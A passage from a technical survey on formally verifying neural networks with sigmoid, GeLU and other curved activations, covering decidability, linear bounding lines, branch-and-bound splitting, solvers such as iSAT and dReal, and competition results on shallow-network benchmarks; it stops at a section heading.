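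The number of stars can double at every neuron, but it usually grows much less because most combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible. For one ACAS Xu property, Antal and colleagues list 13 of the 300-neuron networks, on which the exact method finished with 542 to 13,143 stars.

### Why the sigmoid has no last case

Splitting a ReLU's range at zero leaves two straight pieces and nothing more to split. Splitting a sigmoid's range leaves two curved pieces, and splitting those leaves four. The second derivative of the sigmoid is

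$$s''(z) = s(z)\,(1 - s(z))\,(1 - 2s(z)),$$

which is zero only at $z = 0$, whereas on a straight piece it would be zero throughout. The sigmoid is therefore not linear on any interval, however short. A solver can keep splitting and stop when its bounds are tight enough to decide the property, as branch and bound for curved functions does, but it never reaches cases that it can solve exactly as linear programs.

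The mixed-integer encoding fails for a related reason. Once the solver fixes the binary variables, the remaining linear inequalities describe a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The graph of the sigmoid contains no line segment, so a convex region that lies entirely on the graph can only be a single point. Finitely many binary variables give finitely many regions, and finitely many points cannot make up the curve. Any finite linear encoding must therefore leave out part of the graph or include points outside it.

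Stars have the same problem. Before activation, the two neurons in the example take values in a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The sigmoid bends the diamond's edges, but a star defined by linear inequalities has only flat sides, so it can't represent the resulting shape exactly. The encoding fails with even one sigmoid neuron, so these problems arise in networks of any size.

### Other functions made of straight pieces

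Many activation functions other than ReLU don't cause this difficulty. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives the exact star operations for four of them.

| Function | Pieces | Effect on the neuron's coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 2 | multiply by a small factor below zero, keep above |
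| Hard tanh | 3 | keep between two limits, otherwise replace by the nearer limit |
| Hard sigmoid | 3 | scale and shift between two limits, otherwise set to 0 or 1 |
| Unit step | 2 | replace by one of two constants |

Their 2025 paper extends the method to any function made of finitely many straight pieces, even one with jumps. A function with $k$ pieces splits a star into at most $k$ parts at each neuron, so a layer of hard tanh neurons can produce more stars than a ReLU layer of the same size.

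One of the test networks is shallow, with 60 inputs and a single hidden layer of 60 ReLU neurons. It classifies sonar echoes as rock or metal cylinder, using a hard sigmoid and a unit step at the output. Antal and colleagues tested its robustness around four inputs. When each coordinate could move by 0.01, the exact method took between 4 and 206 seconds per input and showed that the network was robust around two inputs and not around the other two. An approximate version took less than half a second per input but settled only one. At 0.001, both versions proved the network robust around all four inputs, and the exact one took under four seconds for each.

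Verification took 32 milliseconds to find a counterexample for a thermostat network with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons and a unit step at the output. The network should switch off a running heater when the room is between 22 and 23 degrees, but for some inputs it kept the heater on.

The experiments cover less than the theory does, because the hidden neurons in all four benchmark families are ReLUs, with no leaky ReLU or hard tanh. To test the general algorithm, the team ran it on the acasxu networks with each ReLU described as an arbitrary piecewise linear function, and it matched the specialised ReLU method on all 90 instances. They did not compare their program with NNV because they had no MATLAB licence. Their program reads the older NNET format, so a user would first have to convert an ONNX file.

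The names "hard sigmoid" and "hard tanh" can be misleading. PyTorch's hard sigmoid is $z/6 + 1/2$ for $z$ between −3 and 3. The inputs to both neurons in the example stay in that range, so with this function the network computes $y = x_2/3$, and its output never exceeds 0.334. With the real sigmoid, the output reaches 0.462. A proof that the output stays below 0.4 would therefore be correct for the hard sigmoid network but not for the sigmoid network.

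### Could any exact method exist?

Linear methods fail on sigmoid networks, but this does not settle whether another algorithm could always verify them exactly. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Verifying piecewise linear networks is decidable, though slow. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the question for sigmoid networks to one that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s.

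Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical connectives and quantifiers. He then asked whether this still holds when statements may also contain the exponential function, which remains an open question. Isac and colleagues prove that Tarski's question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is $\ln(\max(0, z) + 1)$. Their result assumes rational weights and biases and exact arithmetic.

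In one direction of the proof, the equation $h = s(z)$ is equivalent to $(e^z + 1)\,h = e^z$, so a network query can be translated into a statement with exponentials. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide such statements, so it would also verify sigmoid networks.

The converse has to build the exponential out of activation functions. It uses the identity

$$s^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \ln(1 + x) = \ln x \qquad (0 < x < 1),$$

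in which NLReLU supplies the term $\ln(1+x)$. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the network can then express products. From products and logarithms the proof builds the function $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$, which an earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie shows to be sufficient.

The converse depends on NLReLU, which is rare in practice. For a network with only sigmoids, the theorem shows that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, but it doesn't show that verification is as hard as Tarski's problem. The paper's introduction states the equivalence for smooth activation functions in general, which is more than the theorem proves, and the paper lists removing NLReLU as future work. Antal and colleagues remark in passing that the problem for sigmoid and tanh is "in most cases undecidable", which is too strong because it is not known whether the problem is decidable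 for these functions.

For one hidden layer the answer is known. Isac and colleagues credit Ivanov and colleagues with a proof that verification of sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer is decidable. The example network shows why one layer is easier. Writing $u = e^{x_1}$ and $v = e^{x_2}$ turns exponentials of sums into products:

$$s(x_1 + x_2) = \frac{uv}{1 + uv}, \qquad s(x_1 - x_2) = \frac{u}{u + v}.$$

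The query $y > 0.5$ then contains no exponentials except in the limits on $u$ and $v$, which lie between $1/e$ and $e$. Clearing the fractions and dividing by $uv$ gives

$$v - \frac{3}{v} > u + \frac{1}{u}.$$

The right-hand side is at least 2 for every positive $u$, so $v$ would have to be greater than 3. But $v$ is at most $e \approx 2.718$, so no input violates the property. This proof is exact and does not approximate the sigmoid. The method fails with a second hidden layer, because that layer takes exponentials of fractions such as $uv/(1+uv)$, and no substitution of this kind removes those exponentials. Even with one hidden layer, general algorithms for polynomial inequalities become extremely slow as the number of variables grows.

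Isac and colleagues cite a result showing that computing a network's output range to within a chosen tolerance is NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions that includes both ReLU and sigmoid. So when a small error is allowed, sigmoid networks are no harder than ReLU networks in this sense.

### Solvers that accept the exponential

Some general-purpose solvers, such as iSAT, handle exponentials directly. iSAT combines logical search with *interval constraint propagation*, which keeps an interval for every variable and uses each equation to remove values that cannot be part of a solution. Propagation runs from a neuron's input to its output and back through the inverse function. When it stops making progress, iSAT splits an interval and continues with one part.

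On the example network, propagation alone is enough to decide whether any input violates the property by giving $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$. With $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ as the neurons' inputs, the interval bounds from the previous section are $h_1 \le 0.881$ and $h_2 \ge 0.119$. A violation therefore needs $h_1 > 0.619$, and applying the inverse sigmoid gives $z_1 > 0.49$. By the same reasoning, $z_2 < -0.49$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ must lie between −0.51 and 0.51, which lowers the upper bound on $z_1$ to 1.51. Repeating these steps narrows the intervals further.

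| Round | Remaining range of $z_1$ | Remaining range of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| start | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.49 to 1.51 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 to 1.24 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.96 to 1.04 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 4 | none | none |

In the fourth round, $h_1$ can be at most 0.74, but a violation would require more than 0.76, so no violation exists. Plain interval arithmetic had to split the inputs because it propagates bounds only forwards.

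Grundt and colleagues compared three ways of encoding a sigmoid for iSAT. The *compositional* encoding builds the sigmoid from the exponential function and basic arithmetic. The *dedicated* encoding uses a propagation rule they wrote for the sigmoid. The *approximating* encoding covers the curve with boxes of width 0.5, which takes 34 conditional statements per neuron.

Sixteen networks were trained to advise a train on emergency braking. Each had three inputs and two to five hidden layers, with 24 to 500 hidden neurons in total. Two larger networks recognised handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons in two layers. Every run had a four-hour limit.

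| Task | Runs | Dedicated | Compositional | Approximating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, four different input regions | 64 | 36 finished | 32 finished | 26 finished |
| Train, must brake when too close | 16 | 8 finished, 6 of them proofs | 4 finished, 2 of them proofs | not run |
| Digits, pixel changes up to 1% | 360 | 119 proofs | 118 proofs | not run |

On the first task, runs averaged 1.83 hours with the dedicated rule, 2.15 with the compositional encoding and 2.67 with the boxes, counting each timeout as four hours. The boxes were probably slowest because they bring back the case splitting that a solver for curved functions should avoid, as Grundt and colleagues also suspect.

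The largest networks that iSAT proved safe on the braking task had 200 hidden neurons. On the digit task, full robustness for one image on one network required nine proofs, one for each wrong digit, so iSAT's 119 proofs can establish it for at most 13 of the 40 combinations of image and network. The experiments included no network with one hidden layer and no other verifier, so they give little basis for ranking iSAT against current tools.

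iSAT rounds its intervals outwards, so rounding errors cannot remove a real solution. Often, though, it returns only a *candidate solution*, a small box that may or may not contain a counterexample.

dReal, a solver that Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013, makes this kind of uncertainty part of its guarantee. The user chooses a small positive number $\delta$, and the solver gives one of two answers. "Unsat" proves the property, as usual. "δ-sat" means that the query has a solution after the solver loosens every constraint by $\delta$. This is called *δ-complete* solving, and it always finishes in principle when the variables have bounded ranges.

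dReal does not guarantee a definite answer when the property holds by less than $\delta$. Written as a single inequality, the example query is $s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2) > 0.5$, and the true maximum of the left side is 0.462. With $\delta = 0.001$, the loosened query still has no solution, so dReal must answer "unsat". With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold drops to 0.45, which the network exceeds near (0, 1), so dReal may answer "δ-sat" even though the property is true. Running the network on the returned point shows whether it is a real counterexample. If the query has a separate equation for each neuron, dReal loosens each equation separately, and large weights can magnify the resulting errors from layer to layer.

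### Sigmoid networks came first

Verification of sigmoid networks predates the ReLU-only verifiers. Antal and colleagues (2023) trace the formal verification of neural networks to 2010 work by Pulina and Tacchella on a sigmoid network. According to Grundt and colleagues, the network predicted the final position of an industrial robot arm from its joint angles. The tool, NeVer, replaced each sigmoid with a row of boxes enclosing the curve and passed the result to HySAT, the predecessor of iSAT. If HySAT found no violation, the real network was safe. If it found one, NeVer checked whether the violation also occurred in the real network and, if not, narrowed the boxes and tried again. Pulina and Tacchella also proposed repairing the network by adding these false alarms, with correct labels, to the training data.

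The example network needs two of these refinements. Boxes of width 0.5 allow outputs as high as 0.549, which gives a false alarm. Halving the width to 0.25 lowers this bound to 0.508, which is still too high, and halving it again to 0.125 lowers it to 0.486, which proves the property. Each halving doubles the number of boxes per neuron, whereas a ReLU never needs more than two cases. Seven years later, Reluplex used that advantage to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU neurons.

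## Bounding sigmoid and other curved functions

NeVer's boxes need two rounds of halving to prove the example property. Current verifiers enclose the sigmoid between two slanted lines instead, and on the same example one pair of lines is enough. Such an enclosure is a *linear relaxation*. It replaces the equation $h = s(z)$ with two inequalities,

$$a_L z + b_L \;\le\; s(z) \;\le\; a_U z + b_U \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u,$$

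where $[l, u]$ is an interval that contains every input the neuron can receive. Both sides are linear, so a verifier can combine the lines of many neurons by ordinary algebra. The true value always lies between the lines, so a property that holds for everything between them also holds for the network.

### Choosing the two lines

The best-known construction comes from CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives the bounds from the shape of the curve. Below zero the sigmoid bends upwards, so it lies above its tangents and below any chord, the straight line joining two of its points. Above zero it bends downwards, so it lies below its tangents and above its chords.

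| Input interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| below zero | chord between the endpoints | tangent at any point of the interval |
| above zero | tangent at any point of the interval | chord between the endpoints |
| across zero | line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$ | line through the right endpoint that touches the curve at some $d \le 0$ |

In the third case, the upper line has to satisfy the tangent condition

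$$\frac{s(d) - s(l)}{d - l} = s'(d), \qquad s'(d) = s(d)\,(1 - s(d)).$$

The left side is the slope of the line from the left endpoint to the point at $d$, and the right side is the slope of the curve at $d$. No simple formula gives $d$, so CROWN finds it by binary search. For $l = -2$, the line's slope is 0.2041 and the curve's is 0.2055 at $d = 0.9$, while at $d = 1$ they are 0.2040 and 0.1966. Both equal 0.2041 at about $d = 0.917$.

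On an interval such as $[-2, 0.5]$, the line from the left endpoint would touch the curve only outside the interval, so the chord serves as the upper line. Tanh and arctan bend the same way as the sigmoid, so the same table works for them.

### The example in full

The example network computes $y = s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and the property is $y \le 0.5$. Plain intervals gave only $y \le 0.762$. The calculation with linear bounds is as follows.

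1. The two hidden inputs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both range over $[-2, 2]$, which is the third case in the table.
2. The upper line has slope 0.2041 and passes through $(-2,\ 0.1192)$, so its height at zero is $0.1192 + 2 \times 0.2041 = 0.5273$ (computed before rounding the slope). Since $s(-z) = 1 - s(z)$, the lower line has the same slope and height $1 - 0.5273 = 0.4727$ at zero. Rounding outwards gives
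$$0.4725 + 0.204z \;\le\; s(z) \;\le\; 0.5275 + 0.204z.$$
3. The first hidden value enters $y$ with weight +1, so an upper bound on $y$ needs its upper line. The second enters with weight −1, so the bound needs its lower line.
4. Substituting both lines gives
$$y \le 0.5275 + 0.204(x_1 + x_2) - 0.4725 - 0.204(x_1 - x_2) = 0.055 + 0.408\,x_2.$$
5. The largest value of $x_2$ is 1, so $y \le 0.463$ and the property is proven.

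The input $x_1$ cancels because it enters both neurons with weight +1, both lines have the same slope, and the output subtracts one neuron from the other. With unequal slopes, a term $(a_U - a_L)\,x_1$ would remain and loosen the bound. Plain interval bounds treat each neuron separately, so they cannot use this cancellation.

The result is also close to the true maximum of 0.462. The network reaches this maximum at (0, 1), where the hidden inputs are 1 and −1. The lines touch the curve near these inputs, at 0.917 and −0.917.

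To account for rounding in step 2, a verifier must always round away from the curve. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two hidden neurons and prints the upper line as $0.527 + 0.204z$. With those rounded numbers, the line dips about 0.0004 below the sigmoid near $z = 0.917$, so it is no longer a sound bound.

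### Carrying the lines through a larger network

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it replaces every neuron by one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and collects the terms. It ends with a bound of the form $y \le A x + c$ in the network's own inputs. If each input can move by at most $\epsilon$ from a centre $x_0$, the largest value of the right-hand side is

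$$A x_0 + \epsilon \|A\|_1 + c,$$

where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the example $A = (0,\ 0.408)$, $x_0 = 0$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $c = 0.055$.

The verifier can draw a neuron's lines only after computing the neuron's input interval, so it first runs the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn, treating that layer as the output. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total work grows as $m^2n^3$, whereas exact methods can take exponential time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Curved activations took about a fifth longer than ReLU on their large networks for colour photographs, and about a third longer on smaller ones for handwritten digits.

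DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) also gives each neuron one upper and one lower line. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out that the two methods are thought to be equivalent on ReLU networks but use different lines for sigmoid and tanh. Their comparison on 100 images of handwritten digits shows how much the choice of lines affects the results. Each entry below is the number of images for which a method proved robustness, and "6×100" means six layers of 100 neurons.

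| Method | Sigmoid 6×100 | Sigmoid 9×100 | Tanh 6×100 | Tanh 9×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 30 | 38 | 38 | 18 |
| CROWN | 53 | 49 | 18 | 44 |
| PRIMA (bounds groups of neurons together) | 53 | 56 | 61 | 52 |
| VeriNet | 65 | 56 | 31 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 62 | 62 | 65 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | 71 | 62 | 65 | 59 |
| Images that survived an attack | 93 | 92 | 94 | 96 |

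CROWN does better than DeepPoly on three of these networks but clearly worse on the fourth, tanh 6×100, so neither set of lines is better everywhere. The method in the fifth row uses CROWN's approach but adjusts the lines for each property by gradient descent, which raises the count on tanh 6×100 from 18 to 65.

### What "tightest" means

A natural way to compare two relaxations is by the area between their lines. VeriNet's developers chose lines by this measure, and on $[-2, 2]$ it selects the slope-0.204 lines of the worked example. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, most of them at East China Normal University, show that the smallest area doesn't always give the best result. Their network has the same hidden neurons as the example but a different output, which simplifies to

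$$q = 7\,s(x_1 - x_2) - s(x_1 + x_2),$$

and the property is that $q$ stays above zero. The next table compares several choices of lines on both networks, recomputed without intermediate rounding.

| Lines on $[-2, 2]$ | Area between them | Example: $y$ at most | Second network: $q$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal, as in plain intervals | 3.05 | 0.762 | −0.046 |
| tangents at the endpoints, slope 0.105 | 1.37 | 0.552 | 0.164 |
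| the lines of the worked example, slope 0.204 | 0.22 | 0.463 | −0.075 |
| tangents at 1 and −1, slope 0.197 | 0.28 | 0.462 | −0.028 |
| best possible lines for each network | | 0.462 | 0.307 |
| true extreme value | | 0.462 | 0.334 |

Although the endpoint tangents enclose six times the area of the slope-0.204 lines, they prove the second property and the slope-0.204 lines do not. The reverse is true for the first property. The output weights explain these results. The second network reaches its minimum where $x_1 - x_2 = -2$, and the output weight there is 7, so any error in the lower line at −2 is multiplied by 7. The endpoint tangent is exact at that point. The example network reaches its maximum at hidden inputs of 1 and −1, so tangents at those two points give its true maximum.

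Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore define tightness for the network as a whole. A choice of lines is *network-wise tightest* if no other choice gives a better upper or lower bound on any output. For a network with one hidden layer, they find such lines by using gradient descent to move the points where the tangents touch the curve. On the second network, this gives a line of slope 0.204 above one neuron's curve and an endpoint tangent below the other's.

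With several hidden layers, the search is no longer convex, and a gradient method may get stuck at a poor solution. For these networks the paper's tool, NeWise, applies a fixed rule to each neuron separately. The upper line must meet the curve at the right end of the interval and the lower line at the left end, so that neither widens the neuron's output range. Among such lines, the rule picks those with the least area between line and curve. The paper proves that these lines are also the network-wise tightest when all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. The example network meets neither condition, and the rule gives it the endpoint tangents, which fail to prove the property.

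Reported gains are usually increases in the *certified radius*, the largest input change for which a method can prove robustness. NeWise's best gain is 251.28%, in a setting where its lines are provably tightest. Typical gains are smaller. On a digit-classification network with five layers of 100 neurons and non-negative weights, the average radius rose 28%, from 0.0071 to 0.0091. The best gain reported for convolutional networks was 122.22%.

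The older methods differ much less from each other. The team ran three of them on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet's lines gave the largest radius on 13 networks, and those of another tool, DeepCert, gave the largest on the other seven. The two tools' radii never differed by more than about 3%.

*DualApp* (2022) addresses a different source of looseness. In deeper layers, a verifier usually overestimates the neurons' input intervals, so the lines it chooses may fit poorly over the values that actually occur. DualApp also computes an underestimate of each interval, by sampling or gradient descent, and uses it to guide the choice of lines. The reported improvement over earlier methods is up to 71.22% on a collection of 84 networks. This problem doesn't arise in the first hidden layer, where the neurons' inputs are linear functions of the network's inputs and their intervals are exact.

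### Splitting a curved neuron

Even the best lines can be too loose to prove a true property. For example, the second network satisfies $q \ge 0.32$, since the minimum of $q$ is 0.334. But any straight line that stays above the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$ has a height of at least 0.527 at zero, where the sigmoid is 0.5. At the point (−1, 1), the hidden inputs are 0 and −2, so no choice of lines can give a lower bound on $q$ above $7 \times 0.1192 - 0.527 = 0.307$.

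Splitting the range of $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ at zero solves the problem. The upper line can then be the chord $0.5 + 0.190z$ on $[-2, 0]$ and the tangent $0.5 + 0.25z$ on $[0, 2]$, both of which equal the sigmoid at zero. With the endpoint tangent for the other neuron, each half gives $q \ge 0.334$, so one split proves the property.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, automates this for general curved functions. It first tries to prove the property without splitting. If that fails, it repeats four steps:

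1. take an undecided part of the problem from a pool;
2. choose a neuron and a point $p$, and split the neuron's interval $[l, u]$ into $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$;
3. draw new lines on each half and compute new output bounds;
4. discard each half that is now proven, and return the other to the pool.

It stops when the pool is empty or time runs out.

For ReLU the only sensible splitting point is zero. For a curved function, Shi and colleagues choose the point that leaves the least total area between the lines:

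$$\min_{p}\; \int_l^p (U_1 - L_1)\,dz + \int_p^u (U_2 - L_2)\,dz,$$

where $U_1, L_1$ and $U_2, L_2$ are the upper and lower lines on the two halves. The best point can be surprising. For the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$, the area is 0.219 before splitting and 0.163 after a split at zero, but about 0.151 after a split near 1.2 or −1.2. Area is again only a guide. In the $q \ge 0.32$ problem, a split at 1.2 leaves the part from −2 to 1.2 with the same bound of 0.307 as before, so the verifier would have to split again.

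GenBaB computes these points in advance for intervals between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 112 seconds for one with sine activations. GenBaB can then reuse the table for every later property of the same network.

Choosing the neuron is harder because computing the exact effect of every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first attempt, it stores lines that bound each neuron's input directly in terms of the network's inputs. To score a split, it recomputes only the lines immediately after the neuron, then uses the stored lines as a shortcut back to the inputs. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, saves time by dropping some of the linear terms, which makes its estimates less precise.

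### How much splitting helps

Shi and colleagues tested the method on networks they had trained to classify small colour photographs, allowing changes of up to 1/255 per colour value. For each network, they kept up to 100 images that plain CROWN failed to verify and for which an attack found no counterexample. Each run had a time limit of 300 seconds. In the table, "simple splitting" uses a version of BaBSR adapted to curved functions and always splits in the middle.

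| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GeLU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

The easy images were removed beforehand, so these numbers are not general success rates. They do show that the benefit depends heavily on the activation function and network size. The sine networks gained most, probably because a wave that rises and falls within one interval is especially hard to enclose between two lines.

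Most of GenBaB's advantage over simple splitting comes from choosing better neurons to split. On the sigmoid 4×100 network, the new scoring rule alone raised the number of proofs from 34 to 57, and the precomputed splitting points added one more. The points helped more on GeLU 4×100, raising the number from 74 to 82. With larger input changes, splitting can add almost nothing. At 8/255, it raised the number of proofs only from 34 to 35 on the GeLU network, though it still raised it from 16 to 37 on the sigmoid 4×100 network.

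Splitting helped less on the digit networks in the earlier table, adding nine proofs on one network, one on another and none on the remaining two. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the hard images were too loose for splitting to tighten enough before the time limit, possibly because those networks were not trained for robustness. For such networks, better bounding lines may help more than a longer time limit.

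### Marabou's refinement

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Marabou's developers Wu, Tagomori and colleagues refine the relaxation only where it has allowed a false counterexample. Marabou already handles piecewise linear functions exactly, so the method starts with CROWN-style lines for the sigmoids and lets Marabou search for a violation. If Marabou finds none, the property is proven. Otherwise, the method compares each sigmoid's output in the violation with the function's true value.

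In the $q \ge 0.32$ problem, Marabou could return the point (−1, 1) with a first hidden value of 0.527 for an input of 0. The true value is 0.5, so the violation is false. The refinement adds a bound made of two straight pieces that meet the curve at that input:

$$h \le \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.190z & \text{if } z \le 0,\\ 0.5 + 0.25z & \text{if } z > 0.\end{cases}$$

These are the same two lines that proved the property by splitting, but here the false counterexample determined the neuron and the point. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough to exclude a false value for an S-shaped function. Their program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. They also tried using fine piecewise linear bounds on every sigmoid from the start, but this was much slower.

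The main experiments joined an image generator, with sigmoids in its last layer, to a ReLU classifier. The generator changed the image, for example by slanting a digit or adding fog to a photograph, and the tool searched for the largest change it could prove harmless. On the first pair of digit networks, this change averaged 0.104 with lines alone, 0.139 when Marabou also treated the ReLUs exactly, and 0.157 with the sigmoid refinement. The refinement accounted for about a third of the improvement, and average time on the largest proven change rose from 8 to 84 seconds. All ten pairs of networks showed some gain.

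The team also tested PRIMA with the refinement on ordinary sigmoid networks. Proofs rose from 52 to 65 out of 100 on the 6×100 network and from 57 to 96 on the 9×100 network. At least four of those 96 proofs must be wrong, because Shi and colleagues found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images in that benchmark. This casts doubt on the implementation rather than the method, which has been proven sound. The experiments show that a 2022 version of Marabou could process sigmoid networks, but anyone planning to use it for this should first run the three small queries on the example network.

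### GeLU, Swish and softmax

Newer architectures often use functions that are neither piecewise linear nor S-shaped. GeLU, common in transformers, is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Swish is $z\,s(\beta z)$ with a constant $\beta$. According to the online guide *Beyond ReLU*, the main difficulty for verifiers is that both functions fall before they rise. On $[-2, 2]$, GeLU is −0.046 at the left end and 1.954 at the right, but its minimum is −0.170, near $z = -0.75$. A tool that evaluated only the endpoints, which is safe for the sigmoid, would miss the lowest values and could report that it had proved a property that is false.

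Linear bounds still work if the tool accounts for this when choosing them. For an interval that contains zero, Shi and colleagues use the chord as GeLU's upper bound and a tangent as its lower bound. They compute the two tangents that each pass through one endpoint of the curve on that interval, then use gradient descent to choose a point of tangency between those two. With these bounds, splitting raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74 on a GeLU network with residual connections.

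They did not test Swish. A verifier that supports products and sigmoids can bound Swish's two factors and then their product, but may lose precision because both factors depend on the same input. For $\beta = 1$ on $[-2, 2]$, multiplying the factors' intervals gives a lower bound of −1.76, while Swish never falls below −0.28.

Softmax has several inputs, so it needs planes instead of lines. It consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and α,β-CROWN can bound each operation separately. Multiplication, which transformers also use to combine their inputs, shows the idea. If $x \ge x_l$ and $y \ge y_l$, then $(x - x_l)(y - y_l) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

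$$xy \;\ge\; y_l\,x + x_l\,y - x_l y_l.$$

The upper limits of $x$ and $y$ give a second plane below the product in the same way. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, so gradient descent can optimize the weights.

Bounding softmax in parts is a general approach, but it can give looser bounds than a method designed for the whole function. Wei and colleagues published bounds for the whole softmax function in 2023. On the largest of their three self-attention networks, they proved 206 of 500 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 176 without splitting and 232 with GenBaB. α,β-CROWN with GenBaB also proved more instances on the two smaller networks.

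GenBaB's results on complete vision transformers are limited evidence about curved functions, because those transformers also contain ReLUs. On one of them, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49, but splitting only the ReLUs already gave 47. Splitting the curved operations as well added one or two proofs on each of the four transformers tested.

### Why these methods stay incomplete

A verifier that uses one pair of lines per neuron can fail to prove a true property, such as $q \ge 0.32$, even with the best choice of lines. Splitting removes this limit. On an interval of width $w$ on one side of zero, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint both stay within about $0.012w^2$ of the sigmoid, so halving the interval cuts the largest possible error to roughly a quarter. If a verifier keeps splitting every neuron and bounds each part accurately, the errors eventually become smaller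 than any positive margin, so in principle it can prove every property that holds with such a margin.

If a property holds with no margin, the verifier may keep splitting forever, because splitting shrinks the error but may never eliminate it. This does not happen with ReLU networks, because splitting eventually leaves only linear pieces. Marabou's refinement may also never finish, because each round removes a false counterexample but there is no limit on the number of rounds.

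In practice, the verifier usually reaches its time limit first. On the sigmoid 9×100 digit-recognition network, GenBaB proved 62 of 100 images robust, an attack found counterexamples for eight, and the remaining 30 were undecided.

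## Whether depth is an obstacle: verifying shallow networks

General ReLU verifiers accept networks with one hidden layer, because case splitting, star sets and linear bounds all work through a network layer by layer, and a shallow network just has fewer layers. Ladner and colleagues report results for two benchmarks that consist entirely of such networks. Each of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave correct answers on both, but several proved almost nothing about the networks.

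### Results on two shallow benchmarks

SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks, each encoding a random logical formula. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed it to catch bugs in verifiers. He generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct verdict for every instance was known before any tool ran.

safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, has 1,080 instances and allows 20 seconds for each. Its designers see such networks as filters that screen what a larger chatbot receives. One data set concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical advice. The property is that every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the positive class.

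| Tool | SAT ReLU: proven | violated | incorrect | safeNLP: proven | violated | incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | 278 | 659 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 390 | 573 | 86 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 387 | 660 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 258 | 639 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 | 139 | 585 | 0 |
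| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 | 254 | 645 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 161 | 644 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 203 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 | 262 | 579 | 54 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 161 | 662 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 | 162 | 0 | 661 |

As in dist_shift, the incorrect results may be false proofs or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, which is consistent with its zeros in both "violated" columns. NeuralSAT proved all but 28 of the 418 true properties in safeNLP, so at least 58 of its 86 errors there were on false properties.

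Finding counterexamples in SAT ReLU was much easier than proving that there are none. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples, which is enough for half marks on this benchmark, but completed no proofs. SobolBox found 49 with a special search mode for inputs whose values are all 0 or 1.

The safeNLP networks are tiny, but a quick calculation was not enough to prove most of their true properties. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 161 of the 418. The two leading tools proved all 418 within the 20-second limit.

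### A logical formula as a one-layer network

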